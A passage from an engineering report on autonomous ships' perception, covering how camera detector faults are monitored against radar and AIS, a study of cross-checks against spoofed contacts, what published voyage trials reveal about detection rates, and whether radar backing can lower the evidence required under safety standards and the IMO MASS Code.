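| 6 points | 92 vessels | 5.3 vessels |
| 9 points | 515 vessels | 8.5 vessels |
| 12 points | 2,505 vessels | 11.6 vessels |

Each 3-point increase in the alarm threshold adds only about three vessels to the delay but makes false alarms about five times rarer. But a ship that meets ten suitable vessels an hour would still take 51 minutes on average to reach 9 points with the faulty detector, and at 18 knots it would travel 15 nautical miles in that time. Milder faults take longer to detect. If the miss rate only doubles, from 10% to 20%, the 9-point alarm takes 61 vessels on average.

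Because of these delays, the monitor can catch a lasting fault, but probably not in time to help the ship avoid the first boat the detector misses. The ship still has to rely on the rules for doubtful tracks to avoid that boat.

### Bearings, classes and confidence scores

Matched objects also provide evidence of a fault. The difference between an object's camera and radar bearings, called a residual, should vary around zero. With Gorad and colleagues' typical camera error of 0.43 degrees, a half-degree shift would be hard to detect in any one measurement. Averaging over nine vessels with independent errors reduces the uncertainty to 0.14 degrees, which makes the shift detectable. Software that corrects such shifts automatically can hide the fault. One method that Kreis and Kiefer tested adjusts for heading error using matches that stay consistent over successive images. A monitor should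 track the size of that adjustment, because a correction that keeps growing may mean that the camera mounting is coming loose.

A drop in the detector's confidence scores can warn of failure before it starts missing ships. If the average score for ships one mile away falls from 0.85 to 0.55 (invented figures) and the detector reports anything above 0.5, it may still report most of those ships, but it is close to losing them. A sudden change in an object's class is also suspicious when radar shows the same object on a steady course. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, cite a similar rule for cars, under which an object classed as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should still be classed as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five frames.

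### Finding out which sensor is wrong

If the camera and radar disagree about an object, either could be wrong, but a third channel can show which. If radar and AIS agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably wrong. This check works only for vessels that transmit AIS, and it assumes that at most one channel is wrong.

Antonante and colleagues apply a general version of this rule, originally developed for computers with several processors. A system that compares sources in pairs needs at least 2k + 1 of them to identify up to k faulty ones. With two sources, it can detect a fault but can't locate it. With three it can locate one fault, and with five it can locate two. This guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover enough pairs and each comparison fails whenever exactly one of its two sources is wrong. The example in an earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability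 of Perception Systems* (2020), likewise allows a unique diagnosis only when a single module is faulty.

A fault shared by two sensors can make a majority vote wrong. A compass error shifts camera and radar bearings together, so a simple vote would mark AIS as faulty unless the monitor detected that every AIS target was offset by the same angle.

Antonante and colleagues tested their method on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The car had a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the monitor made 18 comparisons between their outputs and the fused result. It checked for missing or false objects, position differences of more than 2.5 metres, and conflicting classes. The test for missing objects compared only the number of objects each source reported in the area both could see. A ship's monitor should compare matched objects instead, because the count would stay the same if the camera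 missed a boat but marked a wave crest as an object.

The best statistical method correctly classified 93% of the possible faults as present or absent. A crude rule that treated both sources as faulty in every disagreement scored 85%, and one that always treated the source its designers trusted less as faulty scored 92%. These scores are flattering because they include faults correctly classified as absent. Of the faults the statistical method identified, 85% were real, and it found 67% of those present. The crude rule was better at the easier task of detecting that something was wrong, with 89% accuracy compared with the statistical method's 77%. A ship could therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and a statistical method to find the cause. These results come from 165 test samples drawn from the same simulated scenarios as the training data, so they are weak evidence of how either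 would perform at sea.

### The Plymouth study of deliberate deception

Someone may also try to fool the detector deliberately. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested whether comparing channels protects against this. They recorded camera video and the radar, AIS and chart displays on *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel operated by the University of Plymouth, on several days between 2022 and 2024. Three neural networks detected contacts, one each for the camera, radar and AIS pictures. The system then made three checks:

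- whether the other channels also report the contact, if they should
- whether the reported positions agree
- whether the vessel's size according to AIS fits the size of its radar echo.

Each check adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence score if it passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails:

new score = old score ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, kept between 0 and 1

The developer chooses each δ, so the result is not a probability. The system blocks nothing and shows the score to a remote operator.

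The table gives the average error in the scores, where a real contact should score 1 and a false one 0. The test without an attack used 300 scenes. The altered-image test and each test with false AIS or radar contacts used 100.

| Test | Networks alone | With cross-checks | Conventional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.38 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Altered images that create false contacts | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (image compression) |
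| Misleading pattern, camera only | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (training on such patterns) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | not tested |

The cross-checks worked perfectly against a false object in a single channel, because no other channel showed it. They were much weaker against three or five false contacts, probably because false radar and AIS contacts can confirm each other. Image compression did better against altered images, though Walter and colleagues warn that it can erase small, distant vessels. The cross-checks nearly tripled the processing time, from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds.

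When there was no attack, the errors were lower on average with cross-checks than without them, but their range was wider, at 0.77 compared with 0.62. At least one real contact must therefore have ended with a score of 0.23 or less, below the 0.3 at which the networks normally report a contact. Walter and colleagues say the checks work less well when few contacts are around. A small wooden boat that only the camera detects could fail the first check for the same reason as a false object.

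Every attack in the study added something false, and none hid a real vessel from the camera, which is the failure that radar backing is supposed to cover. The study therefore supports using cross-checks to expose deception in one channel, but it does not measure how well they reveal boats the camera misses.

### Faults that the comparison can't reveal

An object that no channel reports never enters the list of expected objects, so the monitor underestimates the camera's miss rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 easy and hard encounters, a monitor that relied on radar would estimate that the camera misses 3.5% of objects. The camera misses 34% of the objects that radar misses, and the ship depends on the camera most for those objects.

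Rough seas can make the camera detector look better. Radar loses small boats in the waves, so the list of radar contacts used to check the camera contains only large ships, which the camera finds easily.

In quiet water there may be no detections to compare. A ship that meets two vessels a day would take more than four days on average to reach the 9-point alarm with the faulty detector. Charted buoys help near the coast. The horizon and the ship's own bow can reveal a dirty or misaligned camera anywhere, but they can't show whether the network still recognises boats. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* makes a similar choice in its position monitor, using the less accurate shoreline estimate instead of the buoy-based one because buoys are often out of range.

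A faulty reference sensor can make a working camera detector appear to fail. In one simulation, Geissler and colleagues set one of 12 highway radars to accept tracks too readily. The miss rates of its two neighbours rose because they couldn't confirm its false tracks, while its own miss rate barely changed. On a ship, radar tracks of wave crests would likewise make the camera seem to miss vessels. Counting only objects that both radar and AIS report would prevent this, but would also leave out the boats without AIS that a detector trained on AIS labels is most likely to miss.

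An alarm can also stop while the fault continues. Antonante and colleagues simulated a deer crossing the road, which radar detected and the camera missed. The first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view while the camera and lidar were both missing it. The sensors no longer disagreed, so the alarm cleared for a few metres of travel. The researchers suggest that the monitor could take earlier detections into account, since an object is unlikely to have vanished. A ship's monitor could do this by keeping the radar track for a while after the last echo.

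### What to do after an alarm

Antonante and colleagues leave how to respond to a detected failure to future work. On a ship, the response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much time remains to act, because many alarms will be false.

The mildest response is to lower the assumed detection probability for the camera, so that the tracker no longer deletes good radar tracks when the detector finds nothing. The ship should keep using the boxes the detector draws, since they can be correct even if the detector misses half of all vessels. If the detector is instead drawing too many false boxes, the tracker should assume a higher density of false detections. The ship can also run the lens washer to check whether the misses stop.

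If the disagreements continue, the ship should slow to a speed at which its other sensors can detect a small boat in time to avoid it. This speed may be very low in waves, because radar can then lose such a boat even within a mile. The ship should also call an operator immediately and show which vessels the detector missed, with the camera images and radar echoes, so that the operator can judge whether the camera or the reference is wrong.

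If no operator responds, or radar is also doubtful, the ship needs a fallback state that its designers have planned for that stretch of water. In open water this might mean stopping or holding position. In a narrow channel with a strong current, stopping could put the ship aground, so it may have to continue slowly to a safe anchorage.

The ship should not resume relying on the camera just because the alarm has stopped. A detector that misses half of vessels has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting ten in a row, so ten straight detections are good evidence of recovery from that fault. But a detector that misses 20% would pass the same test 11% of the time, and a healthy one that misses 10% would pass only 35% of the time.

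## What trials and voyages have reported about fused perception

Companies usually report the distance sailed, voyages completed and certificates received in trials of autonomous ships. None of these measures how often the camera and radar miss the same object. Lloyd's Register has published detection scores from a voyage on a working container ship, but they cover only the camera system and contradict each other. Accounts of Japan's four autonomous ships and Norway's Bastø 6 ferry describe the sensors without giving detection rates.

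### The Lloyd's Register voyage

In an assessment announced in 2026, Lloyd's Register, a classification society that certifies ships, tested Orca AI's camera system on a feeder container ship, which carries containers between large and small ports. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles in five days, from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta via Bar in Montenegro. Orca AI's SeaPod unit, mounted above the bridge, has visible-light and thermal cameras. It assisted the crew, who also had radar, AIS and their own eyes. The announcement mentions encounters at night and with small craft but does not report visibility, rain or sea state.

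The trial team made 98 observations, about every 30 minutes in open water and every 5 minutes in heavy traffic, covering 739 relevant targets. It reported that 94% of SeaPod's detections were correct (precision) and that SeaPod found 98.6% of the real targets (recall). It also reported 635 correct detections out of the 739 targets, which doesn't fit those scores:

- With 635 correct detections, a precision of 94% implies about 41 false alarms, and a recall of 98.6% implies 9 missed targets. These add up to 685, not 739.
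- If all 739 were real targets, SeaPod missed 104 of them, and its recall was 86%.

The cameras missed either about 1 target in 70 or 1 in 7. The announcement does not explain the difference, but the team may have left some targets out of the scoring.

The team compiled its list of real targets from radar, AIS, visual observations, and SeaPod's own screen and recordings. Including SeaPod helps because a boat that only its cameras detected can count as real. But the list omits any boat that nobody saw and no sensor detected, so the true recall could be lower than either figure. SeaPod's display was in the middle of the bridge console, and an observer who could see it would find it easier to confirm SeaPod's detections than to notice what it had missed. A stricter trial would have observers list the vessels in view before looking at the display.

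The 739 targets also represent fewer than 739 separate encounters, because a ship can stay in view through several observations five minutes apart. The team could have counted a vessel at the Marsaxlokk anchorage many times. About 63% of the observations took place in congested conditions. If those were five minutes apart and the rest were thirty minutes apart, the congested ones covered only about 23 of the voyage's 120 hours.

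According to Lloyd's Register, the targets included small, unlit or weakly reflecting vessels that radar failed to identify. This is useful evidence that cameras can back up radar, though the announcement doesn't give their number. It also doesn't give the number of objects missed by the cameras that appeared on radar, which is needed to judge radar as a backup. The team could probably work this out from its records, but the sample would be small. If the cameras missed nine objects and radar showed all nine, radar could still miss up to 28% of such objects, at 95% confidence.

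Orca AI's co-founder Dor Raviv cites the more than 1,200 vessels using the company's platform as evidence that better detection leads to safer navigation. That number shows that shipowners want the product, but it does not measure detection.

### Japan's four autonomous ships

Japan has put several autonomous ships into regular service. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) describes MEGURI2040, a programme the grant-making foundation launched in 2020. In early 2022, six ships made demonstration voyages, including one of about 750 km that lasted more than 18 hours. The second stage uses four ships on commercial routes.

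| Ship | Type and length | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 65 m | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | In service from December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with four stops | In service from January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Vehicle and cargo ship, 174 m | Kushiro to Hitachi | In service by late March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 97 m | Kobe to Nagoya | Passed inspection in March 2026, in service by May |

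*Genbu* is the only one of the four designed for autonomous operation from the start. Its navigation system comes from DFFAS+, a consortium led by MTI, the technology arm of the shipping company NYK. According to The Maritime Executive's *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026), which reproduces an Orca AI press release, three SeaPod units give the system an all-round view. The units send data on tracked objects directly to the autonomous navigation system, so errors in that data can affect its decisions.

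The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) adds that *Genbu* combines cameras with radar, and calls the ship "proof of system viability". The article does not report how many objects the ship met or how many each sensor missed. Regular service shows that the operator can run the ship on schedule and that regulators accept the arrangement, but it does not show how well radar detects objects that the cameras miss.

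*Hokuren Maru No. 2* could provide the most informative data. Its round trip of about 1,600 km crosses waters known for thick fog and many fishing boats, according to an update from The Nippon Foundation (2026). The fog would test radar as a backup for the cameras, and the fishing boats would test how well it detects small targets. The update reports that all four ships are in service but gives no detection rates.

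In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the consortium's project director, Satoru Kuwahara, explains that the bridge on these ships can be empty while the crew stays aboard. The design lets people intervene when traffic is dense, when the risk of collision is high or when the system becomes less stable. He says the system is not meant to run around the clock without them.

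The Nippon Foundation describes the ships as equivalent to Level 4 in road vehicles, meaning that they can operate without human intervention in specified areas and conditions. MarineLink (2026) reports that the classification society ClassNK, which uses a different scale, gave *Genbu* the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). Yamada (2026) explains in *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* that level 2 on this scale means people monitor the system in use. Human intervention is basically unnecessary only at level 3. A successful voyage under *Genbu*'s notation is therefore evidence about the system and its human monitors together.

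### What the ClassNK qualification shows

ClassNK also issued a Technology Qualification for Orca AI's part of the DFFAS+ system. In its press release, Orca AI presents this as confirmation that the perception system meets "the performance requirements for autonomous navigation", but gives neither the requirements nor the test results, so readers can't work out a miss rate from the qualification. A system could meet a written requirement by finding 95% of large ships in daylight, or by finding 95% of unlit ten-metre boats at night, which would be much harder.

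The qualification is still stronger evidence than a manufacturer's unsupported claim. In the process Yamada describes, the applicant states what the equipment should do, identifies what is new and how it could fail, and agrees on tests and criteria with ClassNK, which then reviews the results. His slides list target detection and sensor fusion as separate parts of the navigation system, so approval of the camera detector would not by itself show how well the fused system performs.

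ClassNK certificates can cover different things. According to MarineLink, ClassNK verified that an earlier product, Groke Pro, could detect vessels and sea marks in camera data and fuse them with objects from conventional sensors. This verification confirms that the product has these functions, but not how often they work. Ship Technology reports another Technology Qualification for SAS-IBS, a component of a navigation assistance system from the Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. To compare the products, an engineer would need the test results for each.

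The Japanese ships also had to pass a government inspection. For situational awareness, the applicant must show a ship inspector, in simulation or on real equipment, that the system continuously monitors all the information needed for safe navigation. *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) describes this check but gives no minimum detection rate. The test for the collision-avoidance software is more detailed, with 84 basic encounters and further scenarios based on difficult waters, real traffic and past accidents.

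Those scenarios test the ship's manoeuvring but not its detection. Kokubun (2026) states in *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* that the simulator assumes sensor data are "complete and accurate". A pass is evidence that the software steers properly around boats already in its input data. Yamada says that the real-traffic scenarios come from past AIS and radar tracks, so a wooden boat that appeared in neither would also be missing from the scenarios.

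The inspection may not cover every object. While the rules were being drafted, a member of the working group asked whether inspectors would test the detection of drifting objects. Officials replied that they would only if the system was meant to detect them, and not if people were to keep watch for them, according to the minutes, *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), from MLIT, Japan's transport ministry. A certificate is therefore evidence that a ship can detect a floating log or container only if its documents list that function.

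### Bastø 6

The earlier automatic crossings of the Norwegian ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* (also called *Bastø 6*), which runs between Moss and Horten, mainly tested automatic steering and docking, though they are sometimes mistaken for a test of perception. Kongsberg's *First adaptive transit on Bastø Fosen VI* describes the start of a six-month trial in which software handled most crossings with a full crew on the bridge. Kongsberg had not yet fitted the planned anti-collision system of radar and cameras. If an object was on a collision course, an alarm would sound and the captain would take control.

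The crew also had some choice about when to use the automation. According to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing*, the system would control most trips "depending on the weather and other external factors", and officers had to dock by hand at least twice per watch to keep up their skills. If they switched the system off in bad weather, its record would come mostly from easy crossings.

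Later work on the ferry included a system that combines camera, radar and AIS data and shows the result to the navigators on the bridge, according to *SIMAROS*, from the Norwegian classification society DNV. DNV says the system also supports collision avoidance in reduced visibility, but gives no detection rates for the separate sensors or the combination. DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* reports that a follow-up project tested a decision-support prototype from Kongsberg Maritime on the same ferry, again with a person in control.

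The Research Council of Norway lists prototype sensor processing and a draft framework for testing automated situational awareness among the results of SIMAROS. The project's main contribution to measuring perception may therefore be the test methods it helped develop.

### Tests that compared sensors on the same boats

Small research trials provide better comparisons because their test boats carry satellite positioning equipment.

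*Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* compares four ways of tracking an inflatable boat at Ayia Napa Marina in Cyprus: lidar alone, a camera alone, both together, and switching between the two. Lidar gave the most accurate positions at close range, but the camera could still track the boat after lidar lost it. The test did not include radar.

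In the Stone Soup experiment by Larsen and Mathiassen, adding lidar with the best settings improved the tracking score more in the second recording, where targets sometimes disappeared into the radar's blind sector. The larger gain fits the idea that a second sensor helps most where the first has a gap, although part of it may come from the better settings. On a ship, a mast or funnel could create a similar blind sector, which a camera mounted elsewhere could cover.

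In Helgesen and colleagues' land-based trial, cameras established tracks sooner than radar but produced more false ones. Which sensor looks better depends on the measure, so a single score for a fused system can hide a serious weakness. A camera that starts tracks quickly is very useful when a boat comes out from behind a pier, but its false tracks could make a ship stop unnecessarily.

### Why completed voyages say little about rare misses

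A voyage tests detection of small boats only if the ship meets some. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship meets an unlit boat on a collision course once every 1,000 nautical miles on average. On a voyage of 828 miles, the length of the Lloyd's Register trial, it would have a 44% chance of meeting none. A system that misses 1 such boat in 100 would complete 99% of voyages of this length without missing one, and a system that misses half would complete 66% without missing one.

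A voyage without a miss therefore multiplies the odds that the system is the good one by only about 1.5. A voyage without a collision is even weaker evidence, because many undetected boats get out of the way or pass clear by luck. If only one miss in ten led to a collision, the poor system would complete 96% of its voyages without a collision, so a collision-free voyage would hardly distinguish it from the good system.

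Longer service gives better evidence only if the operator counts the relevant encounters. Showing a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 of them. A fleet could sail a long way in quiet water and meet few small boats, or pass thousands of large ships that are easy to detect. Reports should therefore give the number of encounters by vessel size, distance, light, rain and sea state, as well as the miles sailed.

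### AIS as a reference

AIS is convenient for scoring trials because it identifies other vessels without extra equipment, but vessels that don't transmit it distort the scores. In an invented example, a ship meets 100 vessels, of which 80 transmit AIS. The camera detector finds 76 of those 80 and 12 of the other 20, with no false alarms, so its true recall is 88% and its precision is 100%. Scored against AIS alone, its recall rises to 95% because the eight non-transmitting vessels it missed are not counted, and its precision falls to 86% because the 12 non-transmitting vessels it found count as false alarms.

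Adding radar to the reference fills only some of the gaps. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* notes that AIS and radar together still have trouble with small targets and vessels without AIS. The Lloyd's Register team left fewer gaps by using several sources, including people looking out of the window, but all of these could still miss a boat hidden by rain or darkness.

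### How interventions can hide a missed boat

In another Norwegian demonstration, a coastal cargo ship sailed between islands to an offshore fish farm and back. A captain and an engineer on shore monitored the ship and "occasionally controlled" it, according to Kongsberg. An operator who turns the ship away from a boat may prevent a collision, but the turn can also hide that the system failed to detect the boat. Judging the perception system from such a voyage therefore requires knowing why the operators took control each time and what each sensor had detected by then.

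In an invented example, a ship has 200 encounters with no collisions, and the crew takes over in 20 of them. If recordings show that in 6 of those 20 neither camera nor radar had reported the boat by the last moment for a safe turn, the joint miss rate is at least 3% of the 200 encounters, even though the voyage log might show a perfect safety record. The rate could be higher if other boats moved away before anyone noticed them.

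If the crew turns before that moment, the recordings can't show whether the system would have detected the boat in time, because the turn changes what the sensors record next. Analysts should count such an encounter as unresolved, not as a success. They should also check how the encounters in which people took over differed from the rest. If crews take over mainly in heavy traffic, as the Japanese design allows, the remaining encounters will be easier than average.

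People can also fail to intervene. Itoh (2026), in *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships*, describes uncrewed trials in which "shadow personnel" monitor the ship and override its system if necessary. A sample worksheet assumes, for illustration, one error in emergency manual takeover per ship each year, falling to one every ten years with better training. Itoh also warns against overestimating how much safeguards reduce risk. A trial should therefore report perception failures even when a person caught them, because a person might not catch them on a later voyage.

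### The published measures side by side

Each row of the table uses a single measure, but the rows cannot be compared with each other. HOTA is a tracking score, and higher is better. An empty cell means the cited accounts give no figure. The last column matters most for judging radar as a backup.

| Trial and measure | Camera alone | Radar alone | Combined | Missed by both camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
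| Lloyd’s Register, targets found | 98.6% as reported, 86% from the counts | | | |
| *Genbu*, targets found | | | | |
| *Bastø 6*, targets found | | | | |
| Helgesen and colleagues, average time to establish a track | 1.4 s visible light by day, 5 s thermal | 15 s | | |
| Helgesen and colleagues, false tracks | 87 visible light, 113 thermal | 20 | | |
| Larsen and Mathiassen, HOTA | | 74.3 | 81.4, with lidar | |
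| NavEYE, position error for one ship | | 215 m | 70 m, with AIS | |

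## Whether backing by other sensors lowers the evidence required of the camera detector

No published trial reports how many objects a ship's camera and radar both miss. Builders need that number if they want to use a less reliable camera detector because radar backs it up. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A missed object is dangerous only if every channel misses it.
2. Radar is proven equipment and misses few objects.
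3. The camera detector and radar miss objects independently.
4. The camera detector can therefore miss more objects than it could if it worked alone, so its builder needs less evidence of its reliability.

A short calculation shows how much the builder gains:

highest allowed camera miss rate = joint miss target / share of the camera's misses that radar also misses

Suppose the target is 1 joint miss in 10,000 encounters and radar misses 1% of all objects (invented figures). The last column gives the number of encounters without a miss that would support each camera miss rate at 95% confidence.

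| Share of the camera's misses that radar also misses | Camera may miss | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1% | 300 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One third | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| All | 0.01% | 30,000 |

If the misses are independent, adding radar lets the camera's miss rate be 100 times higher. If radar misses a third of what the camera misses, roughly as in the earlier example of easy and hard encounters, the camera's miss rate can be only three times higher. A builder who wrongly assumed independence would accept a camera detector that misses 1% of objects, and both sensors would then miss the object in 1 encounter in 300. Testing the radar alone would not reveal the mistake, because its overall miss rate is 1% in both cases.

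Radar's long record is also weaker support than it seems. IMO's minimum detection ranges apply only when there are no echoes from rain or waves, and most of the record comes from ships where officers adjusted the controls and watched for faint echoes.

The argument also fails if the ship reacts only when both sensors agree. Radar does not make the camera's false alarms more acceptable if the ship reacts to every camera detection.

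### Credit for redundancy in other industries

Two established safety standards allow similar reductions under certain conditions. IEC 61508, the source of the beta factor, lets engineers calculate the failure probability of a redundant system as a whole. Each channel can therefore be less reliable than the system, provided the calculation accounts for failures with a common cause. The standard also rates components from 1 to 4 on how well their development guards against design errors. Two components with the same rating can together count as one level higher only if engineers show that they are sufficiently independent.

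ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers can split a D requirement between two independent components, for example by developing both to level B. They must analyse how the two could fail together, and each component must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

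A ship would often fail that condition. If the requirement is to detect a ten-metre wooden boat in time to avoid it, radar must be able to do so without the camera, and in rough water it often can't.

Both standards also deal mainly with equipment that breaks or contains design errors, not with sensors that miss a boat while working as designed. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers such performance limits for cars. A shipbuilder can borrow the reasoning of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, but neither gives a ready-made rule for reducing the evidence required of a camera detector when radar backs it up.

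### A lower target still needs good evidence

Lowering the reliability target for a camera detector does not by itself weaken the evidence that the detector meets it. If radar backing justifies a maximum miss rate of 1% instead of 0.01%, the builder needs 300 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000 to show with the same confidence that the detector meets the target. Accepting 50 encounters for the 1% target would weaken the evidence, because a detector that missed 2% of objects would pass that shorter test 36% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the full one.

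Backing by other sensors does not make an error in the camera's estimated miss rate less important. If the camera's true miss rate is twice the estimate, and radar still misses the expected share of the objects the camera misses, the joint miss rate is also twice as high as expected.

The builder also needs evidence that the sensors' misses are independent. Collecting it may take as many encounters as testing the joint miss rate directly, which can cancel the reduction in testing. To show that radar misses no more than 1% of the objects the camera misses, engineers need about 300 camera misses in which radar detected the object every time.

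Trials can produce those misses faster than ordinary voyages. If the detector misses 40% of unlit boats on calm, dark nights (an invented figure), 750 runs would provide the 300 misses. Radar might well find all the boats the camera missed, which would be good evidence that it backs up the camera on calm nights. The result would not cover rain, waves, or an unfamiliar boat that the detector misses in daylight.

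The software that combines the channels needs strong evidence too, because it has no backup. If a wrong match or a land mask makes it discard 1 in 5,000 of the objects that the sensors report, the ship fails to meet its target of 1 in 10,000 even with perfect sensors. If the builder reserves half of the target for such errors, the software may lose only 1 object in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 encounters to show. The camera's permitted miss rate, assuming the sensors miss objects independently, then falls from 1% to 0.5%. Engineers can run many of those encounters in simulation because this software works on detections and tracks instead of images, but the simulation has to include realistic timing, heading and position errors.

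### What the MASS Code says

IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the Code is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO plans to begin work on the mandatory text in 2028, although The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggests that the Code could become mandatory as early as that year.

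The Code applies only to cargo ships, so it would not cover the ferry in the earlier example or Japan's *Olympia Dream Seto*. It sets goals and mostly leaves the choice of equipment to designers, although existing SOLAS rules on navigation equipment still apply. The table summarises the provisions that matter most for a camera detector backed by other sensors.

| Subject | Provision | Consequence for the camera detector |
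|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The navigation system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation | No list of sensors and no minimum detection rate |
| Shared causes | The risk assessment should cover single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once | Heavy rain and a wrong compass heading both qualify |
| Mitigation | Protective measures should consist mainly of independent layers, and tests should verify that they work | A builder who relies on radar backing has to test it |
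| Redundancy | Redundant subsystems should keep functions working after component failures, including those caused by design flaws | No explicit demand for sensors based on different physics |
| Software | Developers should test software throughout its life, make it explainable and prevent unintended bias | The same principles for learned and conventional software |

No clause allows less evidence for a component because another one backs it up. The closest provision is a rule that the detail of the approval process should be proportional to a ship's complexity, novelty and risk. A builder could argue that backing the camera detector with radar reduces the risk. But a neural network adds complexity and novelty, so the flag state could use the same rule to demand more evidence.

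The redundancy clause may also have a gap. The Code defines failure as "the loss of the ability of an item to perform the specified function". A detector that never learned to recognise a certain kind of boat has not lost the ability to do so, so a designer might claim that the clause does not apply. The clause on shared causes is harder to avoid because it covers any foreseeable event that affects performance, whether or not anything has failed.

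Under the IMO Code, the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. The Code has no matching provision for detecting other vessels, so a flag state that wants independent camera and radar channels has to require them through the risk assessment. The provision on bias could help with one known problem, that a detector trained only on AIS labels may be biased against boats without AIS.

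The general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The builder and the flag state agree on more specific criteria for each project, so flag states could differ on whether radar backing lowers the evidence required of the camera detector.

### What the classification societies add

Classification societies turn such goals into technical rules. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes its notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS), which took effect on 1 January 2025 and are meant to make these ships at least as safe as conventional vessels. According to Ocean News' *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations*, the notations cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions, and distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. They combine functional requirements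 with the risk assessment from an earlier DNV guideline.

Offshore Energy reports that DNV chose a "deliberately flexible" approach. This leaves room for new sensor combinations, but probably also means that each builder has to make its own case that radar backing should lower the evidence required of its camera detector. ClassNK, too, agreed tests and criteria with each applicant in the Japanese programme.

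DNV has a separate recommended practice for learned components, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). According to Hafver's (2025) slides for DNV, it sets requirements for AI components, their use and the collection of evidence. DNV describes its AI practices as based on claims and evidence, and says they cover how AI components interact with other components, people and the environment. Under this approach, "radar detects the boats that the camera misses" would be a claim about the whole system, and separate test reports on the camera and the radar would not be enough to support it.

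The MASS Code also lists RBAT, a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships, among the methods builders can use. DNV developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Its users describe the automation, analyse the hazards, then analyse the measures that mitigate them, and finally evaluate the risk. They would naturally analyse radar backing in the mitigation step, where they would have to decide how far the radar depends on the same conditions as the camera.

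### Different targets for different objects

How much the other sensors back up the camera depends on the object. The table keeps the target of 1 joint miss in 10,000 and uses invented miss rates for the other channels. Where two other channels cover an object, their misses are assumed to be independent.

| Object | Other channels | Share of the camera's misses that the others also miss | Camera may miss | Encounters without a miss |
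|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship transmitting AIS | Radar and AIS | 0.05% | 20% | 14 |
| Charted buoy | Radar and chart | 0.1% | 10% | 29 |
| Yacht with a radar reflector, no AIS | Radar | 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Small wooden boat in waves, no AIS | Radar, unreliably | 80% | 0.0125% | 24,000 |
| Swimmer or floating log | None in practice | 100% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Backing by other sensors justifies a weaker camera target for the large ship. Even if dependence made the other channels 20 times worse, the camera could still be allowed to miss 1% of such ships. Backing barely changes the target for the wooden boat, so the camera's strictest targets apply to small, faint objects, which are also the hardest for it to detect.

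A single average target would hide a high rate of joint misses for small boats. If small boats make up 5% of encounters and account for all the joint misses, the ship could miss 1 small boat in 500 and still meet an overall target of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. Separate targets by vessel size prevent good detection of large ships from offsetting missed small boats.

The people on the small boat also face most of the danger, since a collision that sinks their boat may only scratch the ship. The opening clause of the MASS Code's risk assessment chapter lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the autonomous ship itself. Other chapters cover human life and other ships more generally. A builder who followed only the opening clause could underestimate the harm from failing to detect a fishing boat.

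The stricter targets in the table may be unachievable. Even the more favourable reading of the Lloyd's Register voyage gives a camera miss rate of 1.4%, more than 100 times the limit for the wooden boat. But the Code's benchmark is a conventional ship, and crewed ships miss unlit boats too. Suppose measurements showed that an officer with radar misses 5% of unlit wooden boats in waves (another invented figure). If radar misses 80% of the boats that the camera misses, the camera detector could miss about 6% of all such boats and the combined system would still match the officer. A realistic benchmark can therefore relax the camera's target far more than radar backing does, but setting one requires measuring how well human lookouts perform in the same conditions.

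### A camera that backs up the radar

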